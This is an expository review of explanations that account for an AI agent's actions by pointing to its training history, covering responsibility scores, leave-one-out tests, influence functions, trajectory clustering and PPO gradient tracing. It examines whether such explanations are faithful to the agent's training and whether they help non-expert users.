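# Explaining an agent's actions through its training history: are the explanations faithful, and do they help non-experts?

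## What an explanation through training history claims

A training-history explanation accounts for an artificial agent's action by naming something that happened in the agent's training, such as an example it learned from or a penalty it received. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of learned computer systems understandable to people. Researchers often intend them for non-expert users, who deal with an agent but have no training in machine learning. In *Responsibility*, Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) summarise the message of such an explanation as "this is what I (the AI) learned that led me to do that".

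*Explainability via Responsibility* (Khadivpour and Guzdial, 2020) illustrates the idea with a level editor for the video game Super Mario Bros., in which a designer and an agent take turns building a level. On one turn, the agent adds some ground and two Goombas, the game's small walking enemies, and the lower Goomba seems to float. The designer can keep it or delete it. To help her decide, the tool shows her a level from the agent's training that someone else built with an AI partner and that also contains Goombas. Khadivpour and Guzdial suggest that she might keep the floating Goomba if she can match it to the ones in that level. The agent and the levels are real, but the scene with the designer is hypothetical, and her reaction is what the researchers hope would happen.

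### The agent and its training

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. Here the environment is the editor and the person using it. The agent responds to a stretch of the unfinished level, 40 squares wide and 15 high, and its actions are additions to that stretch, chosen from 32 components such as ground, pipes and Goombas. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. This agent's policy is computed by a neural network rather than written by hand by a programmer. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. This one takes in the stretch of level and returns a score for every component at every square, 19,200 in all, and these scores determine what the agent adds.

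Training sets an agent's weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. Guzdial, Liao and Riedl (2018), in *Co-Creative Level Design via Machine Learning*, took their rewards from recorded design sessions. They had asked 91 people to each design levels with two older level-generating programs and say which they would rather use again. The preferred program received a final reward of +1 and the other −1, and a program received −0.1 for each of its additions that the person deleted. A discount factor of 0.1 passed the final reward back to earlier turns. By the usual rule, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.1 one turn earlier and 0.01 two turns earlier.

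A trajectory is one recorded sequence of situations, actions and rewards, so each design session makes one trajectory. Network faults corrupted some of the logs and left 122 usable sessions, and the share used for training yielded 1,501 samples. This agent learned from trials that other programs had made, whereas reinforcement-learning agents commonly collect their own trajectories, so that what they have learned so far affects what they meet next. *Friend, Collaborator, Student, Manager* (Guzdial, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the level designer that started from the recorded sessions and kept learning during use, with a reward of +0.1 for each addition a designer kept and −0.1 for each one she removed.

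After training, the agent keeps only its weights, and the three pattern-detecting layers of this small network alone have about ten thousand. The weights don't record which training sessions took place or which session changed which weight. Anyone trying to identify the experience behind an action therefore has to log the training while it runs or estimate the connection afterwards.

### Three claims in one answer

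When a designer asks why the agent added a Goomba and is shown an old level as the answer, the explanation implies three claims: that the session behind the level helped cause the addition, that she will understand the connection correctly, and that understanding it will help her.

The causal claim concerns a training run that never took place. Suppose the engineers had trained the agent without that session. Would it still have added the Goomba? Write f(s, a; D) for the score that an agent trained on data D gives to action a in situation s, and z for the experience in question. The effect of z is then

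f(s, a; D) − f(s, a; D without z).

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this comparison leave-one-out. It requires a new training run for each experience one wants to check, and they describe many later methods as approximations that need less computation. Any method that scores how much a piece of training data contributed to a model's behaviour is a form of training-data attribution. Khadivpour and Guzdial use a score they call responsibility to identify the example that most changed the part of the network most active in the decision. This score differs from the leave-one-out effect.

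A training sample can have a real but small effect. Because 1,501 samples influenced the same weights, even the one that contributed most may have contributed little, and the Goomba might well still appear without it. The phrase "what led me to do that" may therefore overstate the sample's role, since it suggests more than a partial cause.

The claim about understanding depends on what the designer is supposed to conclude. Khadivpour and Guzdial want her to treat the old level as something like the agent's end goal. That may help her guess what comes next, but it doesn't match how the network works. The network stores no target level, and with a discount factor of 0.1, the reward at the end of a session has little effect on what it learns from any but the last few turns. She also sees only the level as it was at the end of the earlier session, whereas the network learned from single turns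 within that session. If the earlier user deleted half of what the partner added, those deletions changed the weights, but she can't see them in the picture. The picture also doesn't show whether the session earned a good reward or a bad one.

People fill such gaps readily. When Guzdial and colleagues gave the later version to 14 published game designers, only three asked for explanations, but almost all of them offered their own theories about what the agent was doing. One designer asked whether the system had an explicit model of the game's mechanics, was told it had none, and still said that it was "adding something to help the players". The explanations in the study described how the network worked and did not include training examples. The study therefore doesn't show how designers would interpret a level from the agent's training, but it does give a reason to check what they would infer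 from one.

The third claim can be assessed only for a specific task. In the editor, the designer might predict the agent's next addition more accurately or reverse fewer of her own decisions. With other agents, the task might be to correct an unwanted behavior or to know when to take over.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Researchers have named three qualities that roughly correspond to these claims. The faithfulness of a training-history explanation is the degree to which the experience it names was a cause of the action. The general notion comes from work on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because every explanation is an approximation. Plausibility is the degree to which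 an explanation seems right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is the degree to which people do a task better with the explanation than without it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls usefulness "utility" and treats all three as complementary dimensions of explanation quality, so a good result on one cannot substitute for results on the others.

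The match is weakest for the claim about understanding, because plausibility is about whether an explanation feels right. A designer can find the old level completely convincing and still draw a false conclusion from it. A survey that asks how convincing it was will not catch the mistake.

Some invented cases show that an explanation can have some of the three qualities without the others. In one, an earlier user kept deleting the ground that the agent placed under enemies. The penalties lowered the agent's scores for placing ground there, and when the engineers retrain the agent without this session, it places ground under the Goomba. An explanation that names the session is therefore faithful. But the session ended in an underground level with no Goombas, so the designer who sees that level finds no connection and makes no better decisions than before.

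Now suppose the tool shows her a level with a Goomba hanging over a gap, exactly like hers, from a training session whose removal would not change the agent's choice. She is immediately convinced, so she keeps the Goomba and expects the agent to put a platform under it on the next turn, but the agent doesn't. The explanation was plausible, but it was not faithful, because the session made no difference to the agent's choice, and it was not useful, because it led her to a wrong prediction.

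An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Suppose a tool explains each of the network's additions by showing the designer a random training level, chosen from the crowded ones when the network gives the addition a high score and from the nearly empty ones when the score is low. The levels seem irrelevant to the designer, and they are, because none of them caused the additions. But after twenty turns she has noticed that a nearly empty level tends to come with an addition she will regret, and she starts deleting those additions sooner.

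That last case adapts a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a system explains a text model's output by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users perform better with this system because the explanations look more convincing when the model is right, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better user performance is no evidence of faithfulness. They also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness directly, since anyone who could do so would already understand the model and not need an explanation. For training-history explanations, this means that a successful user study does not establish the causal claim, which has to be tested against the training process itself.

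### Other answers to "why"

Many explanations of an agent's actions leave out its training. A saliency map highlights the parts of the current input, such as the pixels of a game screen, that weighed most in a decision. The explanations that Guzdial and colleagues prepared for their 14 designers partly worked this way, identifying the four-by-four patch of the level that was most decisive for an addition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that most of them compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Other explanations describe the reward an agent expects. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe methods that split an action's expected reward into parts that are meaningful to people. For the level-design agent, these might be the expected penalty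 for deletions and the expected final verdict.

Both answers can be correct without answering the designer's question. A highlighted patch shows her what the agent was responding to in the current level, and a reward estimate shows how valuable the agent expected the action to be. Neither explains how the agent came to respond to such a patch by adding a Goomba, or where the estimate came from. Milani and colleagues propose combining reward estimates with training history by showing which experiences shaped each part of the expected reward. Training history alone is also incomplete, because even a highly influential old level does not show the designer which feature of her own level prompted the action.

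### Forms and readers

The simplest form of explanation cites a single training example, such as the old Mario level. The example can be smaller than a session. For instance, one method that Milani and colleagues survey looks for single recorded steps whose removal would most change the agent's estimates of future reward.

An explanation can instead present a group of trajectories, such as a dozen drives in which a car came up behind a stopped bus, and attribute the action to what they have in common. This suits behaviour that the agent did not learn from any single episode, but users have to work out the common element themselves. How the group is chosen also matters. One method in the same survey selects trajectories for variety and for the importance of their states. It measures a state's importance by the gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions. A large gap means that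 the choice of action matters greatly in that state, but it does not show that the agent learned its current behaviour from that trajectory.

An explanation that cites a penalized event makes a narrower claim, for example that the car brakes early at this kind of junction because it lost reward for a near-collision at a similar one. People know this pattern from their own lives, so the explanation is easy to understand and also easy to believe when it is false.

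An explanation may also describe the agent's experience in words, without a recording. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's stored experience into text, which a language model condenses into a summary of how the agent behaves. Users strongly preferred these summaries to demonstrations of the agent. Admoni adds that faithfulness is harder to assess as such explanations become more abstract and fluent. The summaries describe the agent's general behavior, so linking one action to one past event would require causal evidence that they do not provide.

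How much each quality matters depends on who is asking. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several reasons people explain things to each other, including learning, checking another person's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. A design partner mostly wants to learn how the agent behaves. If a level from the agent's training helps her do that, she loses little if the level played only a small part in causing the action, and a wrong guess does little harm because it affects only a Goomba in a game.

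A passenger in a self-driving car has more at stake and less time. He wants to know whether the car will brake again at the next junction and whether he should step in. A vivid story about a past near-collision could reassure him without helping him predict what the car will do.

For a person affected by a decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters most. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because its faithfulness has legal consequences. The same applies to an explanation that names past cases from the model's training. If it were unfaithful, the defendant's lawyer would contest the relevance of those cases, and nobody would examine the ones that actually influenced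 the prediction.

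## Finding the training example that most changed the network

An agent's weights hold no record of the experiences that shaped them, so Khadivpour and Guzdial's responsibility method logs how much each training example changes each weight. When the trained agent makes a decision, the method finds the most active part of the network and returns the example that changed that part most as the explanation. The 2020 version, for the Mario level designer, and the 2022 version, for neural networks in general, can return different examples for the same training run.

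### The 2022 formulas

Networks usually process training examples in small groups called batches and adjust their weights after each one. Write w_i for a weight before a batch and w_i′ for the same weight afterwards. Khadivpour and colleagues record the size of the change,

Δw_i = |w_i′ − w_i|,

and add it to a running total for each training example m in the batch:

R_i[m] ← R_i[m] + Δw_i.

Training normally goes through the data several times, so an example can add to its total repeatedly. Every weight has its own list of totals. After training, the most responsible example for weight i is the one with the largest total:

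resp_i = argmax_m R_i[m].

When the network makes a decision, each weight i receives an input x_i and has an output

y_i = g(x_i, w_i),

where g is the activation function, a fixed function that shapes the signals inside the network. The program finds the weight with the largest output and returns the most responsible example for it. Developers decide whether to search the whole network, one layer, or only the neurons that belong to the predicted class. They can also consider several weights with unusually large outputs.

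### Counting within a filter

The 2020 version works on filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the level and respond to local patterns. The level designer's first layer has eight of them. Each filter covers a four-by-four block of squares and has one weight per square for each of 34 level components, or 544 weights in all. For every weight, the program stores the ID of the training instance that changed it most. When the agent processes a level, each filter produces a 40-by-15 map of responses. The program picks the filter whose map has the largest magnitude, counts the IDs stored for that filter's weights, and returns the most frequent one.

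Counting IDs ignores how much each example changed the weights. Suppose a filter has five weights. Example A changed three of them slightly more than any other example did, and example B changed the other two a hundred times as much. The program returns A because its ID appears three times and B's appears only twice. An example can also be returned without a majority of the entries. With 544 weights and hundreds of candidates, a few dozen could be enough.

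In their evaluations, Khadivpour and Guzdial used only the first layer, because it deals most directly with the structure of the level. Each of its eight filters has one winning old level, so this set-up can return at most eight different levels, whatever the agent does.

The technical appendix to the 2022 paper shows a similar repetition. Khadivpour and colleagues looked at 70 clothing images that a small network had misclassified. The network mistook seven pullovers for coats, and six of them had the same most responsible training image. They see this as a clue to where the model fails, but it also means that an explanation for one of these errors may contain nothing specific to it.

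### Adding changes with or without their signs

The 2020 version adds up an example's changes with their plus and minus signs and takes the size only at the end. Khadivpour and Guzdial consider this important because positive and negative changes can counteract each other. The 2022 version takes the size of every change before adding. Suppose two examples each pass through training twice and change the same weight:

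| Example | Changes to the weight | 2020 total | 2022 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, then −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | +0.3, then +0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The 2020 version names B for this weight, and the 2022 version names A.

With one example per batch, the signed totals of all the examples add up to the weight's final value minus its initial value. They therefore divide the weight's net change among the examples, whereas the 2022 totals also include movement that training later undid. Khadivpour and colleagues briefly explain that they only wanted to find the examples with the most impact. But they also describe the returned example as the one that "most positively impacted this weight", which neither version guarantees, because an example that lowered the weight by 0.6 would get the same total as B in both.

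### The case for explaining one particular run

Khadivpour and colleagues object that methods built on the leave-one-out comparison describe the dataset rather than the model. Training involves chance because the initial weights are random and the examples are usually shown in random order. An example that matters a lot in most runs may therefore have mattered little in the run that produced this model. For this reason, they look only at how the model reached its final weights.

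In 2020, Khadivpour and Guzdial called the method's dependence on the order of examples a "quirk". By 2022, Khadivpour and colleagues were presenting its dependence on the particular run as a strength. To illustrate this, they trained a small digit-reading network three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. The three sets of most responsible digits overlapped, but each included some digits that the others didn't. This confirms that the scores change with the run, but it's weaker evidence that they reflect what made the runs different, because a very noisy score would change too.

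Later research supports the underlying argument. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that influence functions, a common way of estimating leave-one-out effects, give two copies of an example the same score wherever they occur in training. Yet large language models often see each example only once, and the order can matter a lot. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 for three rounds on the same text collection. They then estimated which training passages most influenced how it handled a passage from the collection about a military video game. A passage about war history ranked first after the first round, and the video game passage's own copy ranked first after the second and third.

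*MAGIC* (2025) introduces the term "single-model" attribution for predicting how one specific model would have behaved with different training data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead treats a dataset as determining a distribution of possible trained models, and counts an example as influential if removing it changes that distribution. This suits an engineer who plans to retrain with a new seed and wants to know what the data usually produce. But the designer looking at a floating Goomba is asking about one agent that has already been trained, so Khadivpour and colleagues are right to study only the training run that produced it.

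### A record of change is not a test of cause

A study of a single run can still compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Following earlier work by Hara and colleagues, Wang and colleagues define a trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, where "trajectory" means the path of the weights through training. The test omits an example from one training step, keeps the initial weights and the other data the same, trains to the end and compares the resulting model with the original. Like responsibility, this test takes the order of examples into account, but it also shows what difference the example made. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) adds the caveat that, for systems that influence their own future data, the comparison holds the source of those data fixed.

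A log can rank examples very differently from such a test. Suppose a weight starts at 0, and ten identical examples in turn each move it half of the remaining distance to 1. The first moves it by 0.5, the second by 0.25 and the tenth by about 0.001. Both ways of adding up changes give the first example 512 times the total of the tenth. If the first example is left out and the training is run again, the second example makes the move of 0.5 instead, each later one makes the move its predecessor made, and the weight ends up only about 0.001 lower. Leaving out the tenth has exactly the same effect. A log can therefore record every change accurately and still produce a wrong ranking of how much difference each example made.

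Wang and colleagues use an approximation that shows what is missing from the log. It applies to stochastic gradient descent, the basic training rule, in which each step moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest. Rewritten for an action's score f(s, a) and one example per batch, it is

effect of z on f(s, a) ≈ ∇f(s, a) · [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})] · Δw.

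The last factor, Δw, is the signed change that example z made to all the weights at step t. Each bracket describes how one later training step shrinks, enlarges or redirects that change. Within a bracket, η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and H describes how the gradient at that step varies with the weights. The first factor, ∇f(s, a), measures how strongly the action's score depends on each weight after training.

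In the toy case every bracket equals one half, so the nine later steps shrink the first example's effect from 0.5 to about 0.001. Responsibility logs Δw but includes nothing equivalent to the brackets. It uses the activity of a part of the network instead of ∇f(s, a).

### The most active filter and the action

A filter can be very active without having much effect on the agent's action. In the level designer, signals from the first filters pass through two more filter layers and a final layer before the network scores possible additions, and the weights in those layers can amplify or cancel the signals. A filter that responds to ground might be active on almost any Mario level, whatever the agent adds. Khadivpour and Guzdial note that a filter may also be highly active because it gives a strong signal against some action. The old level might then have more to do with an addition the agent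 avoided than with the one it made.

The 2020 version also selects the filter using only the agent's input, regardless of which action the designer asks about. If the agent adds ground and two Goombas in one turn, the designer gets the same level from training whether she asks about the ground or the Goombas. The 2022 version can avoid this in a classifier if the developer limits the search to the neurons for the predicted class.

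One could test a filter's role by switching it off and checking whether the score for the Goomba falls, but neither paper reports such a test. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) instead start with parts of a language model whose function earlier research had identified, such as induction heads, which help the model continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. They then estimate which training samples shaped these parts, so the choice of parts doesn't depend on activity alone.

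### Large changes in the wrong direction

With stochastic gradient descent and one example per batch, the size of each change to the network is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. Gradients tend to be large when the network's output is far from its target, so examples the network handles badly can accumulate high totals. These can include examples that trained it not to do what it is now doing.

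The 2022 appendix shows why the direction of a change matters. Khadivpour and colleagues separated positive from negative changes in the weights of the neurons that represent the ten digits. The images that raised the weights of a digit's neuron most tended to show that digit, often in an unusual form. The images that lowered them most showed similar-looking digits. For example, images of a 5 lowered the weights of the neuron for 3. If the network then mistakes a 5 for a 3, a score based only on the size of the change could return an image that had made that answer less likely.

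The same could happen with the level designer. Suppose an earlier user deleted a Goomba, and the resulting penalty caused the largest change in the relevant filter. The tool would present that session as the reason the agent added a Goomba, although the session had made the addition less likely. Khadivpour and colleagues experimented with separate lists for positive and negative changes and thought they showed promise for regression problems, in which a network predicts quantities rather than categories. The level designer's task is a regression problem, since the agent predicts a value for each possible addition. But separate lists would solve only part of the problem, because raising a weight can lower an action's score if later layers reverse the signal.

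### Early examples and borrowed changes

Early examples often make large changes to the network, and sometimes they do have a large influence on the final result. Wang and colleagues estimated the influence of training batches on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights. The earliest batches had exceptionally high influence, which the researchers attribute to large early gradients and updates. Influence was then low for a long stretch before rising gradually towards the end of training. The batches in the low stretch had lost influence as training continued, especially where later data resembled them. A log of changes would still show their original contributions in full, so it could overstate their importance.

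The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, causes a further problem for the 2020 version. Khadivpour and Guzdial trained the level designer with Adam, which doesn't simply follow the gradient of the current example. It uses a running average,

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t,

where g_t is the current gradient. At the common setting of β₁ = 0.9, the current gradient has a weight of one tenth in this average once training is under way, and earlier gradients share the rest. Even with one example per batch, then, much of the change that the log assigns to one turn of a design session may come from the turns before it. An example with no gradient at all would still receive credit for a change.

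Adam also divides this average by a measure of recent gradient size, so the first example moves almost every weight it affects by the full learning rate, even if the gradient is small. Later moves are generally smaller because gradients from different examples partly cancel in the average.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much the optimizer matters when estimating trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects. They trained several models with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, and compared the estimates with the results of actual removals. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested, an estimate that assumed stochastic gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the true effects, while one that followed AdamW's own rule reached 0.73. In smaller image networks, the estimates were least accurate for early steps, whose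 effects pass through the most later updates. Deng and colleagues did not test responsibility or any reinforcement-learning agent, but their results are a reason to distrust a score that ignores the optimizer. Khadivpour and colleagues trained their image classifiers using stochastic gradient descent with one example per batch, which avoids the worst of this mixing.

### Shared credit in a batch

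With larger batches, the 2022 version adds the whole change to the total of every example in the batch. Khadivpour and colleagues acknowledge that this treats all the examples as equally responsible and may not always be appropriate. If one image in a batch of 32 produces nearly all of a change, the other 31 get the same credit. Shuffling the examples into new batches in each round of training would help separate their effects over time, but not for a model that is trained on its data only once. Two examples in a batch can also have equal and opposite effects on a weight, in which case the weight doesn't change and neither example gets any credit.

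Batches of one remove this problem, and both papers rely on them in their main experiments. Few developers train large networks that way, however.

### From the largest total to a cause

Returning a single example also assumes that one example stands out enough to serve as an explanation. In the digit-reading network, most changes to the final layer clustered around zero and a few were extreme, which Khadivpour and colleagues take as support for singling out a small number of examples. Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in language models, where the top 10 per cent of samples accounted for up to half of the total estimated influence on induction heads. They warn that such scores do not by themselves imply causality, so they retrained the models to test for it. Removing the high-scoring samples delayed or suppressed the heads, while removing random samples had little effect. But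 the heads eventually reached similar strength, and Chen and colleagues conclude that their formation is a collective property of the training data. If removing many high-scoring samples mostly changes when the heads form, one sample is unlikely to explain why they form at all.

The main evaluations in both responsibility papers test whether the named example helps a person, or a computed stand-in for one, to anticipate what the model will do. They don't remove the example and retrain. Khadivpour and colleagues did retrain a network in the 2022 appendix, but for another purpose. They gave 10 per cent of 1,000 images of shirts and T-shirts the wrong label, then checked the images in order of responsibility, corrected each wrong label they came to and retrained the network. After 200 images they had found 24 more wrong labels than with a random order, and test accuracy improved sooner. High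 responsibility totals can evidently help to find suspicious labels. But the experiment measured accuracy across a whole test set, so it can't show whether the example named for a particular decision caused that decision.

A thorough removal test can require many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples, because it averages over 50 random seeds. To check one run-specific explanation for the level designer, the engineers would need only one more training run on the recorded sessions, using the same seed and order but skipping the named example. They could then see whether the agent still adds the Goomba.

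## Attributing a learned action to trajectories and single experiences

Finding the right example by retraining would take 1,501 runs for the Mario level designer, and possibly millions for an agent that collects its own experience. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less computation. Some methods retrain the agent after removing whole groups of experiences, while others estimate the effect of a single experience without retraining.

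### Retraining without a cluster

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) attributes an agent's action to groups of trajectories. Its method applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded trajectories, without acting in its environment during training. Ideally, the method would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the agent's action in a given situation. But even 60 trajectories form more than a billion billion possible sets, so it first groups similar trajectories and then tests only the groups. *TREX* (2026) argues for using trajectories rather than single data points because an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences.

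A sequence model, a neural network for ordered data such as sentences, turns each situation, action and reward in a trajectory into a list of numbers. The average of these lists represents the whole trajectory. X-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups trajectories with similar averages and determines the number of clusters. For each cluster, the researchers train a new agent on all the data except that cluster, with the same initial weights and settings as before.

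To explain an action, the program compares it with what each retrained agent would do in the same situation and picks the cluster whose removal changed the action most. If several tie, it picks the one whose removal changed the dataset least. It measures the change in the dataset by adding up the number lists of all the trajectories, converting the total into proportions and calculating how far the proportions shift when the cluster is missing.

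In one experiment, the agent moved around a seven-by-seven grid. It received +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into lava and −0.1 for any other move. The program sorted 60 trajectories into ten clusters and attributed the agent's move to the right in cell (1,1) to one cluster. The explanation showed three of that cluster's trajectories as chains of arrows. One ran through cell (1,1), and the other two were some distance away. In the video game Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine, the explanation for a move to the left was three series of still frames in which the submarine lined up against enemies coming from the left.

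Non-experts can look at such pictures, and an actual test supports them, because an agent trained without the cluster chose a different action. But that test removed the whole cluster. Deshmukh and colleagues chose the three trajectories by matching them to the current situation and did not test removing only those three. In a later reconstruction of the Seaquest experiment, about 24,000 short pieces of trajectory were grouped into eight clusters, an average of about 3,000 each. A user who sees three of these pieces could easily believe that those three taught the agent to turn left, but the method provides no evidence for that.

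A long trajectory can also contain several different behaviours, which makes it a vague explanation for one action. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and propose attributing actions to segments that each show one meaningful behaviour. Deshmukh and colleagues had also cut their Seaquest trajectories into segments, but by length, at 30 steps each.

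### When almost any removal changes the action

In the grid, leaving out a cluster changed the agent's action in 2 to 14 per cent of situations. In Seaquest, leaving out any one of the eight clusters changed it in 90 to 94 per cent. Since the action nearly always changed whichever cluster was left out, the changes are weak evidence of what any particular cluster taught the agent. A useful control would be to remove as many randomly chosen pieces as a cluster contains. If that also changed about 90 per cent of actions, the agent would simply be sensitive to any change in its data.

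With so many candidates, the rule for breaking ties can strongly affect the attributions. In Seaquest, two clusters received 31 and 26 per cent of the attributions, more than any others, and removing either one changed the dataset less than removing any of the others. These were also the only removals that raised the agent's estimated future reward at the start of the game, from 86.0 to 87.3 and 89.2. This contradicts Deshmukh and colleagues' statement that the original agent's estimate matches or exceeds those of the retrained agents in all their environments.

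The published procedure returns a cluster even when no removal changes the action. All the clusters then tie at zero, and the procedure picks the one whose removal changed the dataset least. A user would get an explanation that looks like any other, although removing any single cluster would have left the agent's action unchanged.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the results. The original team gave them code only for the grid, so they wrote the rest themselves. They also added the games Breakout and Q\*Bert. Apart from a small study with human participants, they examined three claims.

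One was that an agent trained on all the data has a higher estimated future reward than agents trained without a cluster. This held in the grid, Seaquest and Breakout, but not in Q\*Bert or HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Even in the grid, most differences are tiny. In the original figures, removing a cluster lowered the estimate of 0.3061 by 0.0015 or less in eight of ten cases.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the claim that the clusters correspond to recognisable behaviours, and could confirm it only in the grid. In three clusters there, more than 90 per cent of the trajectories shared a pattern, such as falling into lava. In Seaquest they found only one of the three behaviours they looked for, refilling the submarine's oxygen. If researchers can't find what a cluster's trajectories have in common using statistics, a non-expert is unlikely to find it from three examples.

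The third claim, that distant trajectories influence decisions, also held in the grid. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the analysis of cell (1,1), removing the attributed cluster made all four directions equally good, so the agent lost its preference for moving right. In a larger grid with 300 trajectories, they found that for most cells, the average distance to the trajectories that explained the agent's action was more than six. A tool that displayed only the nearest past experience would often miss these trajectories.

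Their Seaquest agent behaved quite differently from the original, with the removal of a cluster changing between 0 and 37.5 per cent of its actions. This may be because they used a newer version of the game and had fewer resources for training. Two clusters received 17.5 and 15 per cent of the attributions even though removing either one changed none of the sampled actions, which the tie at zero may explain.

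Abdel Sadek and colleagues also criticise the method for naming only one cluster per action. Suppose two clusters each contain enough lava accidents to teach the agent to turn away. Removing either one doesn't change the action, because the agent still learns it from the other. The method would therefore attribute the turn to neither, although together they are the reason for it.

### Influence functions and gradient tracing

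Estimating the effect of a single experience without retraining usually involves gradients. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine-learning models in 2017, use only the finished model. At the end of training, the pushes that the examples exert on the weights should roughly balance. If one example disappears, the weights settle at a slightly different point. For a model trained on n examples, the effect of example z on an action's score f is approximately

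−(1/n) ∇f(θ) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, z).

Here θ stands for all the trained weights and ∇ℓ(θ, z) for the gradient of the error on z. H describes how the gradient of the average error varies with the weights, and its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the removal of z's gradient into the resulting change in the best weights. The formula assumes that training has found the best weights for one fixed dataset. This assumption fails for an agent that keeps collecting new data with a changing policy.

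Gradient tracing, best known in a version called TracIn, follows the training run instead. Whenever z takes part in a training step, the method estimates how much z's push raised or lowered f at that moment, and then adds up the estimates:

−Σ_j η_j ∇f(θ_j) · ∇ℓ(θ_j, z).

The sum covers every step j that used z, and η_j is the learning rate. Like responsibility, gradient tracing adds up an example's effects during one training run, but it keeps the direction of each change and measures it against a chosen action. It omits how later training altered that change, which Wang and colleagues track with their chain of bracketed terms.

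### Records from the latest round

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, adapted gradient tracing to online reinforcement learning, in which the agent alternates between collecting data and learning from them. They studied PPO, a widely used training algorithm. In each round, the agent acts with its current policy, stores each step as a record in a rollout buffer, trains on the buffer several times and then starts a new one. In most of their experiments, the buffer holds 2,048 records and the agent uses each one ten times. A record contains the situation, the action, the reward and some calculated values. The most important of these values is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average choice in that situation.

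An early record affects which records the agent collects later, and gradient tracing doesn't follow this route. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by looking at one round at a time, since the buffer stays fixed within a round. To explain why the agent takes action a in situation s, they use the logarithm of the action's probability, log π(a|s), as f. The influence of record i is then

I_i = Σ_j ∇ log π(a|s) · ∇L(z_i),

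with both gradients calculated at each step j that uses the record. L is the quantity PPO tries to increase, so the minus sign disappears. At the start of a round, the gradient of L for one record is its advantage times ∇ log π(a_i|s_i), where a_i and s_i are the record's own action and situation. Each record therefore first contributes

advantage_i × [∇ log π(a|s) · ∇ log π(a_i|s_i)].

Suppose a driving agent has only two weights, and someone asks why it slows down behind another car. In that situation the gradient for slowing down is (2, 1). Here are three invented records:

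| Record | Advantage | Gradient | Dot product | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed down behind a car | +1 | (2, 0) | 2×2 + 1×0 = 4 | 4 |
| Sped up behind a car | −1 | (−2, 0) | 2×(−2) + 1×0 = −4 | 4 |
| Slowed down on an open road | −2 | (0, 3) | 2×0 + 1×3 = 3 | −6 |

A record of speeding up with a bad result pushes the agent towards slowing down exactly as much as a record of slowing down with a good result. A non-expert who sees only a picture of the car speeding up might think the method was wrong. The explanation would need to include the advantage, perhaps as "this went worse than expected".

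Hu and colleagues tracked one such case in a simulated highway over 100 training rounds, looking at which records did most to make the agent slow down when its car was close behind another. Early on, the top records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, largely regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came from similar tailing situations. Towards the end, the influence of most records was close to zero and mostly noise. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed arm.

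This makes a finished agent harder to explain, because users normally meet it after training, when the latest buffer has little to do with how it acquired its habits. On the highway, that buffer contains 1 per cent of the agent's experience. A developer who wanted to show a tailing situation from the middle phase would have to save the earlier buffers and versions of the network, then decide which round to show. Each score applies to a single round, so the scores don't determine which round to choose.

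Hu and colleagues also scored records by their influence on the agent's return, the total reward it collects, and used these scores for their removal tests. They removed the records with negative scores, repeated the round from its starting weights and compared the new policy with the original. Returns mostly improved, whereas removing a similar number of records at random mostly made them worse. Filtering in every round let agents match the best performance of standard training in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds. These results support using return scores to choose data, but an explanation of why the car slows down needs a different test, which is whether removing the records that most favoured slowing down would make it stop doing so.

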